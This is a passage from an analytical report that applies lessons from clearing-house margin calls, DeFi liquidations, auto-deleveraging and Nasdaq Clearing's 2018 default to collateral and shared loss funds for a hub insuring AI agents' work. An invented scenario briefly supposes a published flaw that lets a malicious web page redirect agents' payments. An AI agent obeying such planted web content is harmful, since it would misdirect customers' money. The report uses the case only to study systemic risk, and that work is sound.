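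| Floor | £80,000 | £35,200 | None |
| Buffer | £72,000 | £43,200 | None |
| Ten-year look-back | £65,675 | £150 | £49,375 |
| Limit on increases | £57,600 | £14,400 | £43,200 |

Every row adds up to £115,200, so none of the remedies makes the extra margin unnecessary. Floors and buffers make members pay earlier, including in years without a crisis. At a 10% cost of capital, the floor costs the bank an extra £2,240 a year. The look-back and the limit spare members a large call but leave the clearing house short of collateral, and a member could default during that week. Notice has a different drawback, because it gives everyone the same deadline for selling.

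Margin that stays steady when volatility rises can become too small to cover price moves, as happened in March 2020 with derivatives outside clearing houses. Most large dealers calculate margin on these contracts with SIMM, an industry model designed to respond slowly to volatility. The initial margin that regulators required on them stayed between $43 billion and $51 billion from February to April 2020. But the share of portfolios on which a day's price move exceeded the margin rose from less than 1% in February to more than 5% in March, and the average excess grew from under $5 million to over $100 million.

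### Reform, and the Iran war of 2026

Since then, regulators have tried mainly to make margin calls easier to predict. BCBS-CPMI-IOSCO's *Transparency and responsiveness of initial margin in centrally cleared markets* (2025) made ten proposals. CPMI-IOSCO (2026) consulted in May on adding eight of them to existing guidance and disclosure rules for clearing houses. The additions would describe acceptable ways to meet current standards and would not create new standards.

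The proposals include margin simulators, which a firm can use to estimate what it would owe if March 2020 happened again. Only about a fifth of clearing houses in the 2022 review offered this kind of analysis. ISDA complains that the 2026 draft weakens the wording on simulators. CCP Global (2026) argues that more openness from clearing houses will not be enough unless their members also explain margin to clients, as the other two proposals would require. Each association wants others to do more, but both points are reasonable because a client's margin depends on the clearing house's model and on whatever its broker adds.

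The latest large test came in March 2026, during the Iran war. According to Risk.net's *Iran war drives record CCP margin calls*, the National Securities Clearing Corporation, which clears US share trades, reported a peak daily variation margin call of $11.8 billion for the quarter, more than double an earlier figure of $5.1 billion. Margin also rose quickly in energy markets. It went up by 566% on jet fuel contracts, so a firm that had posted $1 million would have had to post $6.66 million in total. Energy Risk's *Asian banks close out energy clients as Iran war bites* reported that Asian clearing members closed out some of their energy clients.

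Newer margin models seem to have made margin increases less abrupt. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, energy traders faced large, sudden increases. The exchange groups CME and ICE have since replaced the older Span method with models that estimate possible losses directly, and their increases were smaller in 2026. *In Iran war, VAR models ease cliff effect on Ice and CME* reports that the European exchange EEX, which still used Span, had a one-day jump of 105%, the largest of the three. The three list different contracts, so the model may not explain the whole difference. Most clearing houses also avoided a surge in losses that exceeded margin, though *Commodity CCPs buck trend with IM breaches in Q1* names several commodity services that did not.

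### Collateral that rises faster than the risk

In March 2020, margin rose by a smaller percentage than the volatility behind it. Under the Agentic Risk Standard (ARS), collateral can rise by a larger percentage than the estimated failure rate. In *Quantifying Trust*, Hua and colleagues simulated several versions of the standard's collateral formula, including one with a midpoint m of 0.20 and a steepness s of 20. In that version, when the estimated failure rate doubles from 10% to 20%, collateral more than quadruples, from about 12% of the customer's money to 50%. At a 30% failure rate, it reaches 88%.

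The table assumes 100 jobs of $100 each, all for customers who want insurance. It uses the simulation's rates for how often deployers refuse to post collateral and how often customers then go ahead without insurance.

| Estimated failure rate | Collateral per job | Insured jobs | Uninsured jobs | Cancelled jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $11.92 | 80 | 10 | 10 |
| 20% | $50.00 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
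| 30% | $88.08 | 20 | 40 | 40 |

Insurance therefore disappears just as failures become more likely. The exact numbers depend on invented rates, but the pattern will hold wherever larger demands deter deployers.

ARS has no step for asking for more collateral during a job, so a rise in estimated risk affects only new jobs. A hub that copied clearing houses more closely would also recalculate collateral on running jobs, which could set off a spiral.

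### A scenario: one flaw, 200 calls

In this invented scenario, a hub uses the same formula and recalculates collateral every day. Two hundred deployers run their agents on one widely used model. Each deployer has ten jobs, with $10,000 of a customer's money in every job. At an estimated failure rate of 10%, each deployer has posted $11,920 in collateral.

On Tuesday morning, researchers publish a flaw that lets a malicious web page redirect the model's payments. Nobody has lost money yet. The hub raises its estimate to 20% for every deployer using the model and asks each for another $38,080 by that evening, or $7.6 million in all. A deployer with $20,000 in spare cash can post $31,920 in total, enough for only six jobs at $5,000 each. It pauses the other four and returns those customers' money.

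One of the paused jobs is a currency exchange for a travel company, whose agent needs the money to pay a hotel by Wednesday. The agent misses the deadline and loses a booking promised to a client. The travel company uses a different model without the flaw, but the hub counts the lost booking against the company and raises its estimated failure rate from 10% to 15%. The company's required collateral rises from 12% to 27% of the money it handles, so it may have to pause jobs as well.

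Missed deadlines drive this spiral, as falling prices do in finance. Deployers could escape the flaw by switching models, but their agents would lack a track record, and a cautious hub might require even more collateral.

The withdrawal of Fable 5 in June 2026 showed that many deployers can lose the same model in one evening, although it set off no collateral calls. In *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2026) describe a similar danger for banks and investors. Firms that rely on the same few models have similar exposures, and the discovery of a flaw could start a run on positions built on a model's output. They argue from how financial crises work and do not measure how likely such a run is.

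The travel company's call is the least certain step in the scenario. Many customers have time to spare or another supplier. The hub could also decide not to count failures that its own calls caused, if it can trace them in its records.

### Weakening the spiral

Fixing collateral when a job starts, as ARS does, would remove the calls on running jobs, so all 2,000 could continue and only new work would need more collateral. Whoever insures the jobs would bear the cost. With $20 million at risk, a true failure rate of 20% would double the expected loss from $2 million to $4 million, with no increase in collateral or premiums. If the flaw makes it dangerous to continue, the hub should stop the affected jobs whether or not the deployer pays, since a payment does not repair the model.

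Short jobs limit this cost. A ten-minute job will probably finish before the hub recalculates collateral, and a deployer can decline new work without breaking a commitment. But if most jobs are short, an increase in collateral would apply to nearly all work within minutes, so a customer that depends on a steady stream of short jobs could lose its supply almost immediately.

A deployer with $40,000 in spare cash could have met the call without pausing anything. Holding that much costs $4,000 a year at a 10% cost of capital, which a small firm may not be able to afford. Small firms may also be less prepared. In March 2020, 31% of small and medium-sized clients found their largest margin calls unpredictable, compared with 16% of large ones. A hub could publish its formula so each deployer could calculate what it would owe if its estimated failure rate doubled. The hub could also arrange a credit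 line in advance, because no central bank is likely to support it.

A less steep formula has the same effect as a floor. With s at 5 instead of 20, collateral would be 38% at a failure rate of 10% and 50% at a rate of 20%. The call in the scenario would shrink from $38,080 to about $12,200, but deployers would post three times as much in normal times. Hua and colleagues tried steepness values of 5, 10, 20 and 50. Insurance take-up, the reduction in users' losses and the underwriter's final balance were all best at 5 or 10. But their simulated jobs failed independently, so they did not test the effect of one flaw that affects everyone.

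Deployers may also let agents manage their cash. *AI agents for cash management in payment systems* (Aldasoro and Desai, 2026) examines how far generative AI can help manage liquidity during the day in the systems banks use for large payments. The basic task is to send payments on time while keeping enough cash for later ones, much as a deployer must on an ordinary day.

A margin call that reaches every deployer at once is harder to handle, because the best response depends on what the others do. An agent that holds back cash when conditions worsen acts prudently, as the large US banks did in 2020. If hundreds of deployers use the same model to make that decision, they may all hold back payments on the same afternoon. A pooled reserve like AgentBank's would be least able to help then, because they would all draw on it at once.

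## MakerDAO in 2020 and the crypto liquidations of October 2025

A clearing house knows its members and usually gives them some hours to meet a margin call. Lending programs on public blockchains have unidentified borrowers whom it is not practical to sue, so they require collateral worth more than the loan, which is called overcollateralization. Perez, Werner and colleagues (2020), in *Liquidations*, call this a key safety component of such lending. The record of these programs shows how far automatic enforcement can replace knowing the counterparty.

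### How the program lends

Lenders deposit money in a shared pool, and a smart contract (a program that runs on a blockchain) lends it out under fixed rules. Many borrowers want cash without selling a cryptocurrency they expect to rise, so they post it as collateral. The contract gets the collateral's price from a price feed, or oracle, which copies prices from exchanges onto the blockchain.

Suppose a borrower locks up $300 of ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, and borrows $200. The contract requires collateral of at least 150% of the debt, so this loan starts at the minimum. Ether then falls by 10%. The collateral is now worth $270, or 135% of the debt, and anyone may repay part of the loan and take some of the ether at a discount. People who do this are called liquidators, and they mostly use bots.

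If the rules let a liquidator repay half the debt for a 10% bonus, the liquidator pays $100 and receives $110 of ether. That leaves $160 of collateral against a debt of $100, a ratio of 160%. The borrower loses the $10 bonus, and the lenders lose nothing. Repaying the whole debt with this bonus would take $220 of ether, so the lenders are safe if liquidators act before ether has fallen by about 27%.

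Repaying only $75 would have brought the loan back to 150% and cost the borrower $7.50. Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2021) found in *An Empirical Study of DeFi Liquidations* that this kind of excess is built into the large platforms' rules. Aave and Compound let a liquidator repay half of a debt at once, and dYdX let a liquidator repay all of it.

### What liquidation costs in ordinary times

Qin and colleagues collected all 28,138 liquidations on four platforms from April 2019 to April 2021. Liquidators took $807 million of collateral and made a profit of $63.6 million. Borrowers therefore gave up about eight cents for every dollar of collateral sold, assuming the liquidators resold it immediately at the feed's price.

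Lenders seldom lost money. At the end of April 2021, 333 loans on Compound had less collateral than debt. These were 4.2% of its loans, but their collateral averaged only about $80, on a platform that held $10 billion. Aave's second version had 28 such loans. These counts are snapshots, so they leave out any losses the platforms had already written off.

Liquidation works poorly for small loans because the liquidator has to pay a transaction fee. With Compound's 8% bonus and a $100 fee, repaying less than $1,250 of debt loses money, so nobody does it, and the collateral covers less of the loan if prices keep falling. Fees are far lower on some newer networks, but if a hub enforced $20 debts this way, an 80-cent fee would use up the whole bonus for repaying half of a debt.

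More recent data look similar. *A Cross-Chain Event-Driven Data Infrastructure for Aave Protocol Analytics and Applications* (2025) reports almost no bad debt on Aave's third version, where liquidators earn a bonus of about 5%. Liquidation works this well only if liquidators can act while the collateral still covers the debt.

### MakerDAO on 12 March 2020

MakerDAO issues Dai, a stablecoin meant to be worth a dollar, to borrowers who lock up collateral. Ether lost more than half its value over 36 hours on 12 and 13 March 2020, the same week clearing houses made record margin calls. MakerDAO's *The Market Collapse of March 12-13, 2020* (2020) describes what happened next.

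So many people tried to move money at once that the Ethereum network became congested. Fees soared, and many transactions arrived late or failed. Borrowers who wanted to add collateral or repay Dai could not always do so in time.

Price updates waited in the same queue. Ether had dropped to about $88 while MakerDAO's feed still showed a higher price, so loans due for liquidation at around $100 stayed open, according to The Block's *MakerDAO won't compensate Vaults affected by liquidations during the March market crash* (2020). MakerDAO considers the delay helpful because it gave borrowers time to find money, but it helped only some of them. Others lost all their collateral as soon as the new price arrived, according to Consensys' *How the ethereum blockchain network performed during the global market shocks*.

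MakerDAO sold collateral by auction instead of paying a fixed bonus. Bidders first raised their offers of Dai until one covered the debt, and then competed to accept less ether for that amount. In the $200 loan above, the winner might pay 200 Dai for $210 of ether, and the borrower would get the remaining $60 back.

This works only if several people bid. On 12 March, the price fall set off 4,447 auctions on about 1,200 loans, and only about four operators were running bidding bots. One bot, run by the foundation behind MakerDAO, had technical faults for several hours. Another operator ran out of Dai, which was so scarce that it traded at up to $1.13. The other two won many of the auctions, which at the time lasted only ten minutes, by bidding almost nothing. MakerDAO found too little evidence to say whether this was a planned attack.

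If a bidder won the example's $270 of ether for nothing, MakerDAO would lose $200 and the borrower would lose $70. In total, bidders took more than $8 million of ether for nothing, according to Glassnode's *What Really Happened To MakerDAO?* MakerDAO puts its own shortfall at about 5.4 million Dai, around 6.5% of the 83 million Dai that its summary for the month, *Making Maker* (2020), lists as outstanding. The Block reports that borrowers received up to $2.5 million less than they would have if the auctions had worked. Together, MakerDAO's shortfall and the borrowers' losses roughly equal the value of the ether taken for nothing.

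Under MakerDAO's existing rules, holders of another token, MKR, had to cover the shortfall. These holders vote on how the system runs. When an auction raises too little, the program creates new MKR and sells it, which dilutes existing holders much as an emergency share issue dilutes shareholders. By 29 March, the program had sold 20,980 MKR for 5.3 million Dai, or about 253 Dai each. The method succeeded because people were still willing to buy MKR two weeks after the crash. Borrowers had no such protection, and in September MakerDAO decided not to compensate them.

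MKR holders also voted for several changes:

- Auctions would last up to six hours.
- Each auction would sell up to 500 ether instead of 50, so that liquidators needed fewer transactions.
- Borrowers could use USDC as collateral, because its price does not fall with ether's.

Each change had a drawback. During a long auction, the price can move against the bidder, and Qin and colleagues found 641 MakerDAO auctions in which the liquidator lost money. Larger lots require bidders with more capital. USDC depends on its issuer, Circle, and MakerDAO had tried to avoid that kind of dependence.

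MakerDAO relied on voluntary bidders, whereas LCH's members had a duty to bid for Lehman's swaps. A hub that auctions a failed deployer's jobs or collateral should both require its members to bid and set a minimum price. Without a minimum price, one bot could win everything with bids of zero whenever its rivals stop working.

### Closing winners' positions in October 2025

On 10 October 2025, a US threat of 100% tariffs on China sent markets down. More than $19 billion of leveraged crypto positions were liquidated in about a day, according to FTI Consulting's *The Crypto Crash of October 2025* (2025). That figure is the size of the positions, not the losses on them. Several large exchanges used up their insurance funds and turned to auto-deleveraging, a rule for taking money from traders who have won.

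These exchanges sell perpetual futures, which are open-ended bets on a price. *Autodeleveraging* (Chitra, 2025) gives the example of a trader who puts up $1,000 to bet $10,000 that a price will rise. If the price falls by 9%, the exchange tries to close the position while $100 of the collateral is left. But if the price drops straight to 12% below its starting point, the trader has lost $1,200 and somebody on the other side has gained the same amount. The exchange holds only $1,000 of collateral, so it is $200 short.

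The exchange's insurance fund pays first. If the fund is empty, the exchange closes the winner's position at the price where the loser's collateral ran out, 10% below the starting price. The winner keeps $1,000 of profit, gives up $200 and gets all of the original collateral back. Clearing houses can also make survivors share a loss, but only if they are members, and only after other money has run out.

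The exchange must decide which winners lose their positions first. In 2016, the exchange BitMEX began ranking them by profit multiplied by leverage, and Chitra estimates that well over 95% of trading in perpetual futures is now on exchanges that use this formula. If an exchange is short of $1,000 and two traders have each made about $1,000, one can lose all of that profit and the other none, even if they are almost identical. Under a pro rata rule, each would lose about $500. Chitra proves that, under mild conditions, pro rata is the only rule that meets three tests of fairness: larger profits stay larger, the size of the market makes no difference, and nobody gains by splitting an account in two.

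Hyperliquid, which publishes its records on a blockchain, is the only exchange that lets outsiders check in detail what happened on 10 October. It closed $2.1 billion of positions between 21:16 and 21:27 UTC. Chitra estimates that the losing accounts were about $100 million short, and that Hyperliquid took between $45.0 million and $51.7 million more from winners than it needed to. The right amount is hard to set, partly because an exchange has to choose it before knowing what price the losing positions will fetch. Hyperliquid also used the rule repeatedly that evening, although the rule's inventors had meant it to be used once, as a last resort.

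In *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning*, Chitra, Thogiti and colleagues (2026) replayed the same records under other rules. The best rule, which adjusts after each round, cut the excess to about $3 million. The replay cannot show how traders would have behaved under a different rule. Chitra revised his first estimates after critics pointed out that exchanges take profits, not collateral. The revised figures, which are used here, point in the same direction.

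Auto-deleveraging covered the losses within minutes, faster than any clearing house works, and without a vote or a lawsuit. But a trader who had sold futures to protect a holding of ether could lose that protection while ether was still falling. By the end of November, the value of open positions on Hyperliquid was down by nearly half, while Binance's had recovered. Some traders blamed the drop on aggressive auto-deleveraging, though nobody has shown that it was the cause.

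### When the price feed was wrong

The failures of 2020 and 2025 began with real price falls. Two failures on Aave in 2026 began with prices that were wrong.

Aave limits how fast the price of wstETH, a token that earns interest on ether, can rise, so that nobody can inflate it and borrow too much. On 10 March 2026, an automated program set this limit too low. It was supposed to enter an exchange rate from a week earlier, 1.2282, but a safety rule let the rate rise by only 3% at a time, so it entered 1.1919. The program still entered the date from a week earlier. Aave's contract used that date and the lower rate to calculate a maximum of about 1.194, below the true rate.

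The contract treated the 2.85% difference as a real fall. Liquidators took about $26 million of collateral from 34 accounts whose owners had done nothing wrong, according to *Post-Mortem*, a report on Aave's forum. Lenders lost nothing, and staff corrected the settings by hand. The report recommended compensating the borrowers, partly from Aave's treasury. In a reply, LlamaRisk noted that the program behind the update was newly deployed and called for better testing and oversight. Chaos Labs, which operated the program, accepted responsibility.

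The second failure, on 18 April, was much larger. An attacker forged a message to a bridge, a system that moves tokens between blockchains, and stole 116,500 rsETH. This token represents ether that its issuer, Kelp, has invested to earn interest. The theft left copies of rsETH on other blockchains with little to back them, but Aave's price feed still showed their full price. The attacker deposited 89,567 rsETH, nominally worth $221 million, and borrowed about $193 million, mostly in ether. The loans met Aave's requirements, so liquidators could not act.

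Aave's emergency team began freezing rsETH almost an hour and a half after the theft. Aave service providers' *rsETH Incident Report (April 20, 2026)* estimates that lenders could lose $123.7 million if Kelp spread the damage over all rsETH holders, or $230.1 million if it fell only on holders on other blockchains. The report also says, correctly, that Aave's contracts worked as designed throughout, but that design could not detect that the collateral was stolen.

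People solved the problem over the following weeks. According to The Block's *Aave liquidates Kelp DAO attacker's remaining rsETH positions* (2026), firms and individuals contributed more than $320 million to a rescue fund, and Aave's voters agreed to temporarily enter a false price for rsETH so that the program would liquidate the attacker's loans. Some of the recovered money was still frozen in May because it had been claimed by people with court judgments against North Korea, which investigators suspect was involved in the attack.

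*The ack3 H1 2026 DeFi Incident Dataset* (2026) lists 135 incidents in the first half of the year, with losses of $940 million. The Kelp theft was the largest. In the second largest, attackers obtained the keys that control settings at the exchange Drift, which let them choose what counted as collateral and at what price. They took $285 million.

A lending platform can reduce such losses by limiting how much of its funds one bad kind of collateral can affect. *Bottlenecked* (Chitra, Schneider and Thogiti, 2026) compares designs for a platform with seven kinds of collateral. Borrowers may want to borrow up to $1 against each kind, but never more than $3 in total. The platform also needs a reserve to repay lenders if one kind becomes worthless.

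| Design | Money to lend | Reserve | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate pool for each kind | $7.00 | $1.00 | $8.00 |
| One pool open to every kind | $3.00 | $3.00 | $6.00 |
| Seven pools, with each kind able to reach three | $3.50 | $1.50 | $5.00 |
| One pool, with a firm limit of $1 for each kind | $3.00 | $1.00 | $4.00 |

The last design is the cheapest, but it works only if the limit does not reset during an attack and the platform traces every loan to its original collateral. A hub that can identify its deployers could apply the same limit to each of them.

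### What an agent could pledge

Full collateral lets an agent borrow from strangers without a credit check, and evidence from ordinary times suggests lenders would usually be repaid. But it does not help an agent with nothing to pledge. Suppose an agent needs $200 to buy data before its customer pays. If the minimum collateral is 150% of the loan, its deployer must already own $300 of other assets, and a deployer with $300 in cash could buy the data without borrowing.

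A hub could also require full collateral for work. The translation company in the earlier example would lock up $3,000 to secure its $2,000 job for the law firm. Locking up that money for a two-day job costs only about $1.60 at a 10% annual cost of capital. But a company with 50 such jobs under way would need $150,000, which many small firms do not have.

The $3,000 also does not ensure that the translation gets done. If the company fails, the program can only pay out money, as with any other bond. It cannot seize and sell a promise to translate 300 pages as it could ether, and hardly anyone except the law firm would want to buy one.

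The company's fee has an advantage as collateral, because the law firm's $2,000 is already in escrow and a program could send it to a lender. A lender might advance $500 against it to pay for the work. But the escrow releases the money only if the law firm accepts the translation, so the lender has to judge how good the company is, which full collateral was supposed to make unnecessary.

A hub that takes collateral should take it in the currency of the debt. A $10,000 bond posted in ether just before the crash of March 2020 would have been worth less than $5,000 at the lowest point, even if the deployer's agents had made no mistakes. With a bond in dollars, the hub needs neither a price feed nor liquidators. It still needs someone on duty who can freeze an account, because agents could do a great deal of damage in the hour and a half that Aave's team took. It also needs clear limits on that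 person's power to freeze accounts.

Auto-deleveraging has a narrower use, because it suits agents' contracts only where one side has gained from a change in price. If a hub ran short and paid every worker 80% of what it owed them, the translation company would receive $1,600 of its $2,000. A futures trader would lose part of a gain from a price move, but the company would lose pay for work it had already done, and might not cover its costs. The buyer that reserved 3,000 hours of computing at $2 an hour, however, gains $3,000 when the market price rises to $3. A hub could take part of that gain and still leave the buyer no worse off than if it had never made the contract.

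## Nasdaq Clearing in 2018: shared loss funds and failures that come together

In September 2018, one trader's losses used up about two thirds of a default fund that the other members of Nasdaq Clearing had paid into. A clearing house collects this fund in advance, whereas the crypto exchanges took money from winning traders after the fact. A hub for agents could also collect a fund in advance, and each deployer would need far less collateral of its own. This works as long as only a few deployers fail at a time.

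### The bet on electricity

Einar Aas, a Norwegian who had made a fortune trading electricity, bet that Nordic and German power prices would move closer together. He traded futures on Nasdaq's exchange in Oslo and cleared them through Nasdaq Clearing in Stockholm, where he was the only individual among the members.

Suppose German power for next year costs €50 a megawatt-hour and Nordic power costs €35. A trader with Aas's view buys a million megawatt-hours of Nordic futures and sells the same amount of German futures. The trader gains €1 million for each euro the €15 gap narrows and loses €1 million for each euro it widens, whichever price moves.

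The gap widened every day in the week before Monday, 10 September, by €2.65 in total, and Aas met all his margin calls. That Monday, new weather forecasts and a change in German carbon policy widened it by another €5.56. The largest daily change since 2011 had been €1.60, according to Nasdaq Clearing's *Further information regarding Member Default* (2018), and the margin model covered a change of about €4. Aas could not pay in full, and Nasdaq declared him in default at 8:20 the next morning.

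Nasdaq had also halved his margin because German and Nordic prices usually move together, according to BIS's *Two defaults at CCPs, 10 years apart* (2018). Nasdaq charged nothing extra for the size of his position, although he held a large part of a shrinking market and such a position is expensive to sell. The head of a rival clearing house, ICE Clear U.S., told an industry conference that her firm's surcharge for large positions would have covered the whole loss. That is easy to claim in hindsight, but the surcharge does address the expense of selling a large position.

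### Two auctions and a mirror portfolio

Nasdaq invited four members to bid for Aas's portfolio. The first auction, on Tuesday morning, failed. Nasdaq had not hedged the portfolio because it feared that its own trades would move the thin market, according to Risk.net's *Hammer horror*. It made some hedging trades before a second auction on Wednesday evening, which succeeded. The loss exceeded Aas's collateral by €114 million.

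LCH had taken more than two weeks to hedge and auction Lehman's swaps. It could take that long because Lehman's portfolio was fairly balanced and many dealers traded the same contracts, while Aas had one large bet in a small market. Some clearing houses give members a stronger reason to bid. If a member refuses to bid, ICE uses that member's default fund contribution to cover losses before it uses those of members who bid.

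That night, Nasdaq announced that it had closed out the portfolio. The Swedish financial regulator, Finansinspektionen, later found that Nasdaq had not sold Aas's contracts. In the second auction, the winner had agreed to new contracts that roughly offset them, and Nasdaq held both sets until June 2019. Nasdaq called this a perfect hedge. In its *Warning and administrative fine* (2021), Finansinspektionen disagreed, because the two sets had different terms and paid out at different times. It found that Nasdaq had broken a ban on investing in derivatives for longer than a default requires, and had misled its members about the risk they still faced.

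The regulator also criticised how Nasdaq chose and checked its members. Nasdaq required a minimum amount of capital for each category of member, however large the member's positions were. It reviewed members' finances once a year from their annual reports, and before the default it did not check each year whether they could run their operations properly. A hub that admitted deployers based on last year's accounts would repeat this mistake, since a deployer's workload can grow a hundredfold in a day.

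Nasdaq had also miscalculated some margins since 2015 because it mixed up two currencies. Finansinspektionen (2021) later clarified that it had not linked this error to the Aas losses. In a separate inquiry, the regulator found weaknesses in Nasdaq's margin calculations and in the size of its default fund, but closed the case because Nasdaq had a plan to fix them. An appeal court reduced the fine from SEK 300 million to SEK 250 million.

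### Who paid, and in what order

Nasdaq's default waterfall had six layers. Nasdaq gave a reason only for its senior capital, so the other reasons in the table are the usual ones for arranging a waterfall this way.

| Layer | Size | Used in 2018 | Why it comes here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aas's own margin and contributions | Not public | All | He took the risk |
| Nasdaq's junior capital | €7 million | All | Nasdaq set his margin, so it loses money if the margin is too low |
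| Other commodity members' fund | €166 million | €107 million | These members use the same market and can limit the loss by bidding well |
| Nasdaq's senior capital | About €19 million | None | Nasdaq has a reason to keep losses out of the next layer |
| Fund shared with Nasdaq's other markets | Not public | None | Most of these members have no connection with electricity |
| Further calls on members | Set by each member's commitment | None | Members may struggle to find new money in a crisis |

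Nasdaq then required each member to replace 68.2% of its contribution between Thursday and the following Monday, and all of them did. The members' final losses were much smaller, between SEK 250 million and SEK 350 million (roughly €24 million to €33 million), according to figures Nasdaq gave the regulator. Nasdaq had paid them about €20 million, and the rest of the difference presumably came from money recovered from Aas.

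The order of the second and third layers is controversial because Nasdaq put in €7 million and its members €107 million. In *Deconstructing a Default* (2018), a report on the same conference by the futures industry trade association FIA, a Citigroup executive complained that this was not a system in which the defaulter pays. A Eurex Clearing executive replied that putting up 10% of the default fund would cost his firm two years of profits. Both have a point, but a clearing house that stands to lose only 6% of a shared loss has a weak reason to charge a large customer more margin.

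The fund was also large enough partly by luck. Reuters' *High stakes* (2018) reported that it held only €74 million in March 2018, and that Nasdaq raised it to €133 million in June and €166 million on 1 September, ten days before the default. If the fund had stayed at its March size, €33 million of the loss would have passed to the later layers. Nasdaq's senior capital would have covered about €19 million of this, and members in other markets would have paid the remaining €14 million.

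### Cover 1 and Cover 2

Under a rule called Cover 1, a clearing house must hold enough of these resources to cover the largest loss that one member's failure could cause in a crisis. Under Cover 2, which applies to most major clearing houses, it must hold enough to cover the two largest such losses at once.

Suppose that in the worst market a clearing house plans for, its three riskiest members would lose €80 million, €50 million and €30 million more than their margin. Cover 1 requires a fund of €80 million, and Cover 2 requires a fund of €130 million. If all three members fail, the Cover 2 fund is €30 million short.

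The calculation depends on how bad a market the clearing house assumes. Aas's portfolio made up less than 5% of the initial margin in Nasdaq's commodities service, so he would not have stood out on that measure. Yet his default used up €114 million of the €173 million in the two layers of funds behind his own money, and a second loss of the same size would have exceeded the remainder by €55 million.

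Cover 2 also assumes that the surviving members can take over the failed members' positions. John Davidson, president of the Options Clearing Corporation, told the conference that planning for two failures means the fourth to tenth largest members must be able to absorb those positions. In a clearing house for agents' work, the survivors may depend on the same model as the firms that failed, as with Fable 5.

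### Who loses when members share losses

Members of a default fund usually pay in proportion to the risk of their net positions. Suppose a clearing house must collect €10 million from two surviving members. A dealer has bought €100 million of contracts and sold €95 million, for a net position of €5 million. A pension fund has bought €20 million and sold nothing. The dealer pays €2 million and the pension fund pays €8 million, even though the dealer has traded almost ten times as much.

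Kubitza, Pelizzon and Getmansky Sherman (2019), in *Pitfalls of Central Clearing in the Presence of Systematic Risk*, modelled central clearing in a crisis that moves all prices together. In their model, clearing made dealers with balanced positions safer. Among traders with one-sided positions, it helped those on one side of the market but raised the losses that those on the other side could expect from other parties' defaults. In more than 80% of the market conditions modelled, nobody was safer with clearing and loss-sharing than with bilateral netting, because members paid for others' defaults without having a large claim of their own to protect.

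The model leaves out other benefits of clearing, such as easier trading, and takes everyone's positions as given. It does fit the fact that pension funds and insurers seldom choose to become members. *Loss sharing in central clearinghouses*, a 2023 version by Kubitza, Pelizzon and Getmansky Sherman, proposes charging members partly on their total trading. In the example, if charges were based entirely on total trading, the dealer would pay about €9.1 million and the pension fund €0.9 million. Clearing houses run for profit may still prefer the current rule, because dealers who gain more from clearing will pay higher fees.

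A hub would face the same choice. A firm whose agents only sell translations has a one-sided position, while a broker that buys and resells computing time has a balanced one. If the hub charged by net balance, the translation firm would bear most of the cost, and the maintenance firm in the earlier example, whose agents could destroy $10 million of databases, would pay almost nothing. Contributions to a fund that covers failed work should depend on how much harm each deployer's agents could do, which net balance does not measure.

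### Three proposals for agents

In *AgentCity*, Ruan and Zhang propose a public blockchain economy with an insurance pool. A levy on agents' earnings and half of all forfeited stakes fund the pool, and a human adjudicator must approve each payment. The forfeited stakes help because they bring in more money when more agents fail. But if 100 deployers each cause a loss of $1,000 and forfeit $200, the pool gains $10,000 against losses of $100,000. Ruan and Zhang's argument that the pool is adequate rests on invented values. They designed an experiment with 50 to 1,000 agents to study how agents divide work and make rules, not to test the pool.

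In Hua and colleagues' "verifiable agent insurance", each provider pays for verified breaches out of its own reserve rather than a shared fund. One provider's failure therefore cannot drain another's reserve, but the failed provider's customers cannot draw on anyone else's money. If the reserve runs out, claims wait in the order users filed them until the provider adds money or other claims fail. A flaw that affects every customer of one email assistant could leave most of them waiting for payment.

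This is the most tested of the three designs. Besides the benchmark runs described earlier, Hua and colleagues settled 16 test claims on a live blockchain network, where recording a session cost less than a cent. They did not model how large the reserve should be.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, for the companies that build the most advanced AI models. These companies would pay in and cover one another against catastrophes too large for ordinary insurers, such as the collapse of critical infrastructure. The proposal is based on Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, through which American nuclear operators insure one another. Its members have expertise that an outside insurer lacks, and a reason to press one another to be careful. The proposal is preliminary. It has not been tested and does not specify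 in detail what would trigger a payment.

A mutual of this kind would have very few members. If it had five and one caused a $10 billion loss, the other four would owe $2.5 billion each, possibly in the same week that their own income fell because customers were abandoning AI products. Trout and colleagues therefore also suggest bonds sold to investors and a government guarantee.

Simulations in which losses arrive gradually can make a shared pool look safer than it is. In *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026), a simulated pool collected $7.8 million in premiums over 300 days and paid $4.7 million in claims, leaving $3.1 million. Assuming premiums came in evenly, the pool would have held $2.6 million on day 100, so it would have been $2.1 million short if all the claims had arrived that day.

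### One hundred deployers

Suppose a hub insures 100 deployers. Each has a 1% chance of failing in a given year, and a failure costs $10,000. On average, one deployer fails each year, so the expected annual loss is $10,000.

If failures are independent, the chance of exactly k failures is

C(100, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(100 − k),

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k deployers from 100. Adding this up from k = 0 to k = 4 gives 99.66%. A fund of $40,000, or $400 from each deployer, is therefore too small in only about one year in 290. When it does fall short, it usually lacks the money for one failure.

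A Cover 2 fund would hold $20,000 and would be too small in about 8% of years. The rule suits a market with a few large members, where two failures account for much of the risk, but gives too little protection when there are many members of similar size.

Suppose all 100 deployers use the same model, and there is a 1% chance each year that a flaw makes them all fail. The expected loss is still $10,000 a year, and each deployer's own record looks the same as before.

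| | Independent failures | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures a year | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that the $40,000 fund is too small | 0.34% | 1% |
| Average shortfall when it is too small | About $12,000 | $960,000 |
| Average shortfall over all years | About $40 | $9,600 |

The fund would run out about equally often in both cases, but in the second it pays only four cents on the dollar when it does. A hub that looked only at how often the fund would run out could miss this difference. Pooling saves nothing in the second case, because a fund that covered the flaw in full would need $1 million, or $10,000 from each deployer, which is as much as each would have to post without a shared fund.

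Most real cases would fall between these two. If a tenth of each deployer's risk comes from a shared flaw and the rest is independent, the average shortfall over all years is still about $990, roughly 24 times the average when all failures are independent.

Nasdaq could refill its shared loss fund in a few days because Aas was the only member who had failed. If every member failed at once, calling for more money would not help, because nobody would be left to pay.

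### How one agent's failure can lead to another's

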